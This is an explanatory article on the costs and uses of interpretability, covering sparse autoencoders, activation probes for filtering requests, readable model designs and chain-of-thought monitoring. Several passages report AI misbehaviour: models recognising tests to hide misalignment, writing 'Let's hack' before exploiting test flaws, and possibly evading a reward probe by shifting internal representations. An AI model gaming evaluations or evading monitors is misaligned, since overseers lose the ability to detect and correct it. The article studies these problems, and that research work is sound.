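A language model's activations differ from layer to layer, so an autoencoder trained at one point doesn't work at another. DeepMind's researchers trained separate autoencoders for three points in every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of a larger one. They released more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million features in total. The release had more than 2,000 autoencoders counting versions with different values of λ.

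*Gemma Scope* used over 20% of the computing that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a rented chip performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, a fifth of that computing would cost about $250,000. The paper has ten authors, and their time probably cost Google more than the chips did.

Another expense was storing about 22 petabytes of activations. At a single location in Gemma 2 9B, each token produces about 3,600 four-byte numbers, so the activations for eight billion tokens fill about 115 terabytes, roughly 1/200 of the total. The team kept the activations because storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

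Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the tools to every size of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. This involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The release came out in December, nine months after the team announced it was putting less effort into autoencoder research.

Google gives both releases away, so they earn no direct revenue. They let outsiders test sparse autoencoders without paying to train their own, and some of the results most damaging to the technique came from people who used Gemma Scope.

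### A test with a practical task

Researchers can precisely measure a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error and number of active features, but neither measurement shows whether the features are useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test on detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, a task that people outside interpretability care about.

They trained classifiers on 4,046 requests and tested them on another 1,014 of the same kind. The harder test used 3,850 requests from different sources. Some were harmful requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data, and others were harmless requests that looked harmful.

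A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe is less prone to this because it uses only a handful of an autoencoder's features. The researchers therefore expected the linear probe to do well on familiar requests and the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar ones.

The linear probe's AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, was a perfect 1.0 on familiar requests and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using the single best feature couldn't fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

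Part of the trouble was that the autoencoders lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Out of a thousand pairs of unfamiliar requests, the probe would put nearly 50 in the wrong order, up from at most one.

Smith and colleagues did not know what else had gone wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have had difficulty capturing it. Or the concept may exist in the model, but the autoencoder may have learned it badly.

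One task is limited evidence, but an earlier, broader test had a similar result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which two of the DeepMind researchers co-wrote, tested several kinds of probe on each of 113 data sets and kept whichever did best on validation data. When sparse autoencoder probes were added to the options, they were chosen for 14 of the data sets, and average accuracy on new data fell slightly. They also didn't consistently help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

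In one of their failures, a feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. A company that trusted the label would have found that the feature worked poorly on its French customers' text.

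### Finding flaws in the data

DeepMind's team did get one practical benefit from sparse autoencoders, which was finding a flaw in its data. Early in the project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a classifier trained on that data could have scored well by checking punctuation. The team removed this and similar formatting differences before running the comparison.

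The linear probe succeeded partly because it was trained on data that the autoencoder had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone without reading through the data.

However, a simpler method might have found them. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to examine a data set meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, and found that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It gave its highest scores to punctuation, which would have exposed the same flaw.

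In another data set, about a quarter of the labels for whether a sentence was grammatical appeared to be wrong, judging by the majority vote of three language models. Both methods led the researchers to suspect this, but on the mislabelled sentences a single autoencoder feature was right considerably more often than the linear classifier. A company would have to find many such flaws to recover the cost of training an autoencoder, but if somebody else has already released a suitable one, the company can look for flaws almost for free. The autoencoder doesn't have to be for the company's own model, because the flaws are in the data.

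### Marks's objection

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that DeepMind had tested the wrong thing. The test measured whether a classifier does better when it relies on only a few sensible concepts, and Marks saw no strong reason to expect it to. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, sparse probes might generalise no better than linear ones.

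Marks would rather let people read the features' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. In one of Marks's experiments, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession were correlated in its training data. Someone who can find the gender features can switch them off, even without a set of biographies in which the two are uncorrelated. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. This makes the example less impressive, but the argument still holds where no such shortcut exists.

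In the discussion, one commenter asked whether such cases would be common in practice, since a team could put the same effort into collecting better data. A member of DeepMind's team replied that the team had based its decision on several disappointing results, and that the size of the gap still counted against autoencoders. A slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

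For a company that wants to filter requests, the linear probe is the better choice whichever side is right, because it was cheaper and more accurate in the test. If Marks's objection holds, autoencoders might still be worth paying for when a company knows what it wants to remove from a model's reasoning but can't build the data to train a probe. Marks also drew a harsher conclusion than DeepMind did. When an obvious method that involves no interpretability wins, Marks thinks people should lower their estimate of how much interpretability is needed at all, as well as their opinion of autoencoders.

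### Why the test came so late

DeepMind's team announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, though it would keep the tools for exploring puzzling behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team admitted to "significant tactical errors" and said that progress had been much slower than it could have been. It had judged its work by how well autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of features. It now thinks it should have tested them on practical tasks from the start, because nobody knew how much a somewhat lower reconstruction error mattered.

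Its example of a cheaper method comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers calculated the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders had taken a lot of work to develop but did no better at this than the single subtraction.

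In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues blame researchers' incentives for this kind of delay. An interpretability paper can get published for a new method without showing that the method is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat earlier ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has few benchmarks that everyone accepts. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable.

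Orgad and colleagues also complain that researchers often fail to compare interpretability methods with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), which are frequently better at controlling what a model writes. A researcher who includes a strong baseline risks a negative result. A company has more reason to include one, because it pays for the more expensive method every day that it runs. That may be one reason the probe, which offered less to write papers about, reached customers first.

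DeepMind's new rule is to start with the simplest method that might work and add complexity only after it fails. The drawback is that a team demanding early results may abandon research that looks useless for years but later turns out to matter. Google DeepMind sees trying to fully understand networks as one bet among several, which researchers should judge by what it achieves on real tasks, but it doesn't claim that others should stop.

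### Why a linear probe costs so little

A linear probe gives a message with n tokens the score

score = b + (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w·xⱼ means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe averages this over the message, and the company acts if the score passes a threshold it has chosen. Training finds the w and b that best separate labelled examples.

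The company would have computed the activations anyway, because the model needs them to write its reply. In Gemma 2 9B, applying the probe adds about 7,200 operations per token, half of them multiplications and half additions. The model performs around 18 billion, or 2.5 million times as many. An LLM judge has to read the message from the beginning with its own network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge of similar ability could therefore double the cost of serving a request.

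Only a company that runs the model can save money this way, because a business that uses a model through someone else's service normally can't see its activations. A probe also works only on the model it was trained on, so the developer has to retrain it for each new version, whereas a judge's prompt can usually stay the same.

### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, also at DeepMind, built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes needed only 3,175 training examples. This task was harder than the March 2025 task because many legitimate requests from programmers and security staff look much like harmful ones.

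The simple linear probe failed badly on very long requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that each token in the harmful part of a request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any request whose average is above zero. The probe would flag a 100-token request with 20 harmful tokens, because the average is 0.2, but it would miss the same 20 tokens in a 900,000-token request, where the average is almost exactly −1.

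Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this, but a few of 900,000 harmless tokens are likely to score highly by chance. The researchers settled on a probe that scores ten tokens at a time, gives more weight to the ones that matter most, and uses the highest score from any window. This table compares it with the alternatives.

| Method | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, long harmless requests | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed |
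|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Weighted-average probe, trained on long requests | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The last row shows that training on long requests also fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short requests. The long test requests were close to the maximum length Gemini accepts, so a product with a lower limit might not need either solution.

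The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the LLM judge. It missed the same share of short harmful requests and a smaller share of long ones, but it raised more false alarms. Out of a million ordinary short requests, it would wrongly flag about 7,000, compared with about 3,000 for the judge. It also caught fewer of some kinds of disguised requests than the judge did.

A two-stage system does better than either the probe or the judge alone. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the judge. The researchers report that passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than using the judge for everything, and that the system beat the judge at about a fiftieth of its cost. These figures probably describe different settings, since sending 8% of average-length requests to the judge would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all.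 The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are much better established than the gain in accuracy.

A company that handles 100 million requests a day would spend about $11 million a year to run a judge on all of them at $0.0003 per request. A probe would cost about $1,100 a year, and a two-stage system at a fiftieth of the judge's cost would be about $220,000. The saving would pay for a team of engineers to design the probe. A company with a thousandth of the traffic would spend only $11,000 a year on the judge, so it would waste money by hiring anyone to replace it.

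Most of the work went into designing the probes. DeepMind trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points, and had an AI system write and test about 2,500 more designs. The results shaped the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. Google has not published how much these probes save. The savings would also depend on what Google would have done otherwise, because a company that would never have paid to judge every request gains a safeguard from a probe but saves no money.

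### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company with over 44 million monthly users in Japan, wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. The interpretability company Goodfire built the filter with Rakuten's staff and wrote most of the study of the results, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so it had a reason to choose comparisons that made its method look good, but the study also includes an unfavorable one.

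The filter runs each message through a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of reading the activations of the model that answers users. It classifies every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Rakuten didn't want to train on its customers' real data, so the developers trained the filter on invented messages and tested it on real ones.

Here, probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features generalized much better from invented to real messages than probes that used the activations directly. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons why this differs from DeepMind's results. The change in data may have been larger, the autoencoder had fewer features, the task concerned single tokens, and many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The last reason fits Goodfire's finding that the autoencoder gave no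 advantage on English text alone.

Goodfire measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of personal data that a filter finds (R) with the share of its alerts that are correct (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The filter scored 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when the developers prompted it to find the personal data. The small model's activations evidently held far more information than its written answers did. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the prompted model had only its instructions, so some of the 45-point gap comes from training rather than from reading activations.

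LLM judges that are about as accurate as the filter cost from 10 times as much (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times as much (Claude Opus 4.1). Rakuten's savings are far smaller than Google's 10,000-fold saving because Rakuten has to run an extra model to get activations. Its savings come largely from replacing a big model with a small one, and the probe makes the small one accurate enough.

The probes compared less favorably with DeBERTa, a conventional language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task and that was considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. DeBERTa found as many pieces of personal data as the best probe when a match had to be exact, and more when finding at least half of the item was enough. If only accuracy and size mattered, Rakuten could have used DeBERTa and needed no interpretability research.

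Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company can add more probes to the same small model at almost no cost, without disturbing those already in use. If the conventional classifier has 400 million parameters and running costs rise in proportion to size, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model costs as much to run as 20 classifiers. Rakuten would therefore need more than 20 separate filters before the shared model became cheaper. A single fine-tuned classifier can also detect several things at once, as this one did, which raises the break-even point further. The probe might still break even sooner if Rakuten often changes what it wants to detect, because training a probe takes less data and work.

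Rakuten deployed the version with the autoencoder. Goodfire describes this as the first known use of an autoencoder in a company's safeguards for language models. Neither company has said how many messages the system checks or how much money it saves.

### Whether a probe explains anything

A probe in Gemini shows that a request is probably harmful, but not why Gemini responds as it does, so it may not count as interpretability. Rakuten's filter reveals even less about the agent that serves its customers, because the filter reads a different model. Marks wouldn't count a probe used only as a classifier as an interpretability method. DeepMind's team also accepts that its new approach goes beyond interpretability in the usual sense, and thinks the name is unimportant.

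But the name matters for working out what paid off. Google and Rakuten saved money because they had access to a model's activations, and neither had to understand them. A company that takes these savings as proof that understanding its models is profitable might fund something like Gemma Scope and be disappointed.

Understanding the features could still earn money indirectly. If someone reads the features behind Rakuten's filter and notices that it relies on a quirk of the invented messages, as DeepMind's team did with the question marks, Rakuten can fix the filter before it misses real addresses. Goodfire says the features are very interpretable and mentions this advantage, but the study reports no results on it. The final classifier is a random forest, so even if the features were clearly labeled, seeing how the filter combines them would take some work.

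Google didn't need sparse autoencoders to invent its probe-based filter. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes back to 2016, years before the work that popularized sparse autoencoders. But four of the ten *Gemma Scope* authors also worked on the Gemini probes, so some of what Google spent on autoencoders probably went toward training people who built the filter.

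## Language models built to be readable

Probes and sparse autoencoders help people interpret a model that already exists. A developer can also design a language model to be understandable from the start. OpenAI has tried this by removing most of the connections inside small models, and the start-up Guide Labs has built a larger model that routes its predictions through named concepts. Goodfire, which built Rakuten's filter, keeps the ordinary design but wants to use interpretability during training to control what a model learns.

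### Forcing most connections to zero

A language model's weights are the numbers that connect its neurons. In an ordinary model almost all of them are nonzero, so each neuron affects many others, and a single concept can be spread over many neurons that also do other jobs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to prevent this. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

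The models learned from Python code. The researchers then gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task. It froze all the other parts at their average values, so they carried no information about the prompt. It stopped when the remaining parts, which the researchers call a circuit, typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%.

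Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, freezing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. Performance on the task collapsed, so the model did depend on the circuit.

### How the model closes a quotation

Python lets a programmer start a quotation with either kind of mark, as long as it ends with the same kind. In the model's first layer, one neuron turns on for any opening mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second:

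output = Σⱼ aⱼtⱼ

Here aⱼ is the share of the head's attention on token j, and tⱼ is that token's value on the second neuron. As an invented example, suppose the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening mark, and t is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for everything else. The output is then +0.9 or −0.9, and the model closes the quotation with the matching mark.

The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an engineer could check the other 32 to see what else these components do.

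Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so reading the sparse model had exposed a fault in opaque ones. A tester could have found the fault by trying lists of different lengths, but would first have had to think of varying the length.

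The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its parts, including some that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account, have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which is little time for one important behaviour. But a useful coding assistant has a vast number of behaviours, and most are more complicated than matching brackets.

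### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form solid blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second and everything else about 60 trillion, so work that can't use them runs at about a sixteenth of the speed. Better software and training methods could recover some of the lost efficiency, but the researchers think that sparse models can never become as efficient as ordinary ones, and that training a frontier model this way is infeasible.

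The researchers would still like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 for research. At the chip prices assumed earlier for *Gemma Scope*, repeating GPT-3's training would cost about $1.25 million. A sparse equivalent might cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, or $125 million to $1.25 billion. Newer training methods need less computing to reach the same level, which would lower both figures. For a business, the running cost is the bigger obstacle. A company that spends $1 million a year running an ordinary model would have to spend at least $100 million a year to serve the same customers with a sparse one.

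When the researchers enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to read. However, they have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even small commercial models have billions. A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It studied OpenAI's code model and a small model trained on simple stories, so it makes sparse models easier to read but does not extend the approach to larger ones.

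OpenAI's researchers also suggest a cheaper use. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark rather than a double one. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If the method works on larger models, a developer could build a readable companion model for one critical behaviour, such as deception, and keep the ordinary model for everything else.

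### Predictions made from named concepts

Guide Labs makes much less of the model readable, and pays much less for it. Its approach builds on the concept bottleneck, a design in which a model first computes a strength for each of many named concepts and then makes its prediction from those strengths. In the simplest version, the score for each possible next word is

score(word) = Σₖ cₖ × vₖ(word)

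where cₖ is the strength of concept k at that point in the text and vₖ(word) is how much the concept favours the word. Suppose a model is writing about Africa, with "wildlife" at strength 3 and "marine life" at 0.5. If the two concepts favour "lion" by 0.8 and −0.2, its score is 2.4 − 0.1 = 2.3. If they favour "shark" by 0.4 and 1.2, its score is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the model prefers "lion". Anyone can see that "wildlife" made the difference. Anyone can also change the result by raising "marine life" to 2, which lowers "lion" to 2.0 and lifts "shark" to 3.6.

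The formula makes only the last step readable. An ordinary large network still computes the concept strengths, so a user can learn that "wildlife" was strong but not how the network calculated it. OpenAI's circuits, by contrast, run from the input to the answer.

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026. It trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens of text, which it labelled with concepts using its own software. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6.5 × 10²² operations in total. At the same assumed chip prices, the final run would have cost roughly $270,000, excluding labelling, failed experiments and salaries.

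*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. If those models averaged 60 on a set of tests, Steerling would average about 54. A model with less training would be expected to score lower anyway, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of making the model interpretable. It does suggest that the penalty is far smaller than the hundredfold penalty of sparse weights.

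Customers can download the open models for free, so choosing Steerling means accepting somewhat worse answers in return for the concepts, however efficiently Guide Labs trained it. Many customers would also compare it with the much larger commercial models, which are far more capable than any model of Steerling's size.

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. Guide Labs appears to train the model so that its internal features match labelled concepts, and the post warns that this could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any real effect on its decisions. The concepts must have some effect if every prediction has to pass through them, but their labels could still mislead. For a concept labelled "wildlife", a strength of 3.01 instead of 3.00 might carry information unrelated to wildlife, and training would encourage this whenever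 it improved the predictions.

### What Clarity offers

Guide Labs opened Clarity, a chatbot based on Steerling-8B, as an invitation-only research preview in June. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes how a user can click on a passage of the answer to see which concepts the model used to write it and which training passages resemble it most. The resemblance doesn't prove that the passage came from that training data, since the model might have written the same words without having seen it. The user can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the new answer with the old one.

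In one demonstration, a model asked about African fauna doesn't mention fish until the user strengthens the concept "Marine Sea Life". A better prompt would have done the same, and Plant and Guo concede that prompting can often replace strengthening a concept. They make a stronger case for suppressing concepts, because a model told not to mention something may mention it anyway.

Their example of suppression is less convincing, though. When asked to describe a computer scientist, the model describes a man. The user suppresses a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" and gets a gender-neutral description. Plant and Guo take this as a reason for more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring. But the concept's name doesn't mention gender, so a user couldn't have known the effect from the label. Neutral wording also doesn't show that the model would rate a man's and a woman's applications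 equally. An employer would have to test that directly, for example by swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs, and could run the same test on an opaque model.

After the launch, Guide Labs posted about faster text generation, editing single-cell data, and how interpretability changes with scale. It had not announced a larger model by the end of October.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire hopes to avoid both the computing bill and the lower scores by leaving the model's design unchanged. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026 by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, sets out the plan. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what the model is about to learn from each example and let it learn only part of that.

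The essay gives the example of a text that solves maths problems in pirate slang. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths, but it also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire takes the change that the text would make to the model and measures how strongly it points along each feature of a sparse autoencoder. Some features concern maths, some concern pirates, and others reflect incidental traits of the text, such as its encouraging tone. A developer could then keep the part of the change that concerns maths and discard the part that concerns pirates.

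Deleting the pirate part of each change doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the same habit. McGrath reports that other algorithms allow this kind of selection, at least for fairly simple behaviour. He acknowledges that for pirate slang, a developer could rewrite the examples in plain English instead. The method would be more useful for unwanted lessons that nobody had noticed in the data.

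Goodfire's best measured result concerns hallucinations, false statements that a language model invents. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out factual claims in a model's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers used the results to train one probe that finds factual claims in the model's activations and another that predicts whether each claim is false. During reinforcement learning, the model tried different ways of dealing with a doubtful claim, and probes supplied the reward.

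Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the trained model hallucinated half as often. Its scores on standard tests did not fall, and grading each attempt cost about a ninetieth as much as using an LLM judge (Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*). If a judge cost one cent per attempt and training needed ten million attempts, the bill would drop from $100,000 to about $1,100. The developer would still pay for Gemini to label the examples for the probes, but that cost need not grow with the length of training.

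As with Google's filter, nobody has to understand why the model behaves as it does, and the improved model is as opaque as the original.

### Whether training spoils the check

Many safety researchers object to using interpretability in this way. Suppose a probe detects false claims by measuring activations along one direction, and training rewards the model for a low reading. The model could learn to stop making false claims, or it could keep making them but represent them along another direction. Either change would earn the reward, but the second would make the probe useless, and the developer may wrongly believe the problem is gone. Amodei's essay proposed keeping interpretability as an independent test of a finished model, and training the model to pass that test would defeat its purpose.

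Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail like this. It therefore runs the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the trained model has written. The trained model can then raise its reward only by changing its text, not by rearranging its activations. McGrath says the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations, which surprised the company.

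That is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour and comes from the company that sells the method. Even with a frozen copy, the model can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies, such as claims too vague to register as claims. A developer would need to check some answers independently to notice this.

For the wider problem, McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. This makes financial sense because training tools have to run constantly and so must be cheap, while a developer tests a finished model only once before release and can use slow, thorough methods. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too. McGrath describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing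 before anyone used them on a frontier model.

### Whether ordinary models are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published a 26,000-word post questioning whether anyone needs to redesign models. Researchers have long believed that most neurons respond to unrelated things. That belief is the main reason for sparse autoencoders and sparse weights. Cammarata reexamined a famous example, a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats, and concluded that it responded to a V shape found in both.

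*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also summarises evidence Goodfire has published from language models. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single identifiable role, and automatically written descriptions of the neurons helped predict their behaviour. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same is true of those laboratories' models.

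Other researchers are sceptical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, knowing what each one responds to is only part of an explanation. An engineer also needs to know how neurons combine to produce an answer, and the sparse models still have a large advantage there. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* could explain many of the weights in sparse models one by one, but could not do the same for ordinary models. If neurons turn out to be readable, a developer could get part of the benefit of legible design for free, which would make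 it harder to justify paying for the rest.

### Investors' money and customers' money

Investors have valued this work highly. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, from backers including B Capital, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* puts Goodfire's total funding above $200 million. Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in its first large round, led by Initialized Capital.

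In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused security breaches over the summer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information.

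There is much less public evidence of sales. Goodfire, Guide Labs and Resect AI, another interpretability start-up, have not published their revenue or how many customers renew. Goodfire refers to customers, and its funding announcement names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente as organisations it works with, but these partners may pay, share costs or only provide a model to study. Rakuten is the clearest case of a company using Goodfire's work in a live product, although neither company has disclosed a price. Guide Labs names no customers for Clarity and asks interested companies to get in touch.

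Goodfire's main product is Silico, launched in April 2026. It combines software for inspecting and changing models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire invites companies to request early access and gives no price. Verdantix lists a Mac version for individual researchers to download, a version for companies to run on their own computers, and some consulting. Goodfire had already changed course once. It promised programmable access to the inside of a model with its earlier platform, Ember (Goodfire), and it withdrew an earlier interface in the same month it announced the $150 million.

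The partners Goodfire names also differ from the buyers Amodei had in mind, who would pay for explanations of decisions such as mortgage refusals. Several of these partners work in biology and medicine, where a model may have learned something that scientists don't know. Goodfire studied a Prima Mente model of chemical marks on DNA and identified a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. In another project, feedback from a model's own activations increased the number of usable candidate materials it generated by about 30%. A drug or materials company might pay well for such discoveries. Apart from running more laboratory experiments, it would have no cheaper way to get knowledge out of a model without interpreting it.

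The companies that would gain most from language model interpretability are the least likely to buy it from a vendor. Those with enough traffic for a probe to save a lot of money can usually pay their own researchers to build it, as Google did, and many smaller companies have no access to a model's activations. That leaves firms that run or train their own models but have no interpretability team. OpenAI's interest suggests that even a large developer may prefer to buy the expertise, but a takeover would not give Goodfire a market of paying customers.

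## Readable reasoning in language models

OpenAI and Guide Labs had to give up some performance to make their redesigned models readable. Developers of reasoning models gave up none at first, because these models write out a chain of thought to improve their answers, and the text happens to be in ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) attributes this to luck. The readable text may not last, because a company that finds a cheaper way to get the same answers has a commercial reason to stop producing it.

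### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. The number of layers limits how many steps in a row the model can take before it has to write something. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the written text. The model writes down an intermediate result, which then goes back in at the first layer.

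If a model has 50 layers and each layer can do one step, a single pass covers 50 steps. A problem with 400 steps that each depend on the one before therefore takes at least eight passes, and the model has to write down an intermediate result after each of the first seven. A real model writes far more than seven tokens, because one token holds very little information. To multiply 347 by 86, for example, it might write down 27,760 and 2,082 before adding them.

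Some of a model's reasoning has to appear in the text, and people can read it because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so use words roughly as people do. Later reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct final answers, and that reward does not require the steps to stay in plain English.

### What the text is worth to a developer

When models exploit a flaw in a test, they often write in their reasoning that they are about to, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues report that developers who read this reasoning have also found bugs in their own tests, and cases where a model recognised that it was being tested.

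OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to compare monitors that read a model's chain of thought with baseline monitors that see only its actions and final answer. In one type of evaluation, researchers change the model's task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the text that the change affected the model's behaviour. Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting.

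Chains of thought are also cheap to read. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, an LLM judge can read a 10,000-token chain of thought for one cent. Using Anthropic's autoencoder to put the activations behind a text of that length into words would cost about $50.

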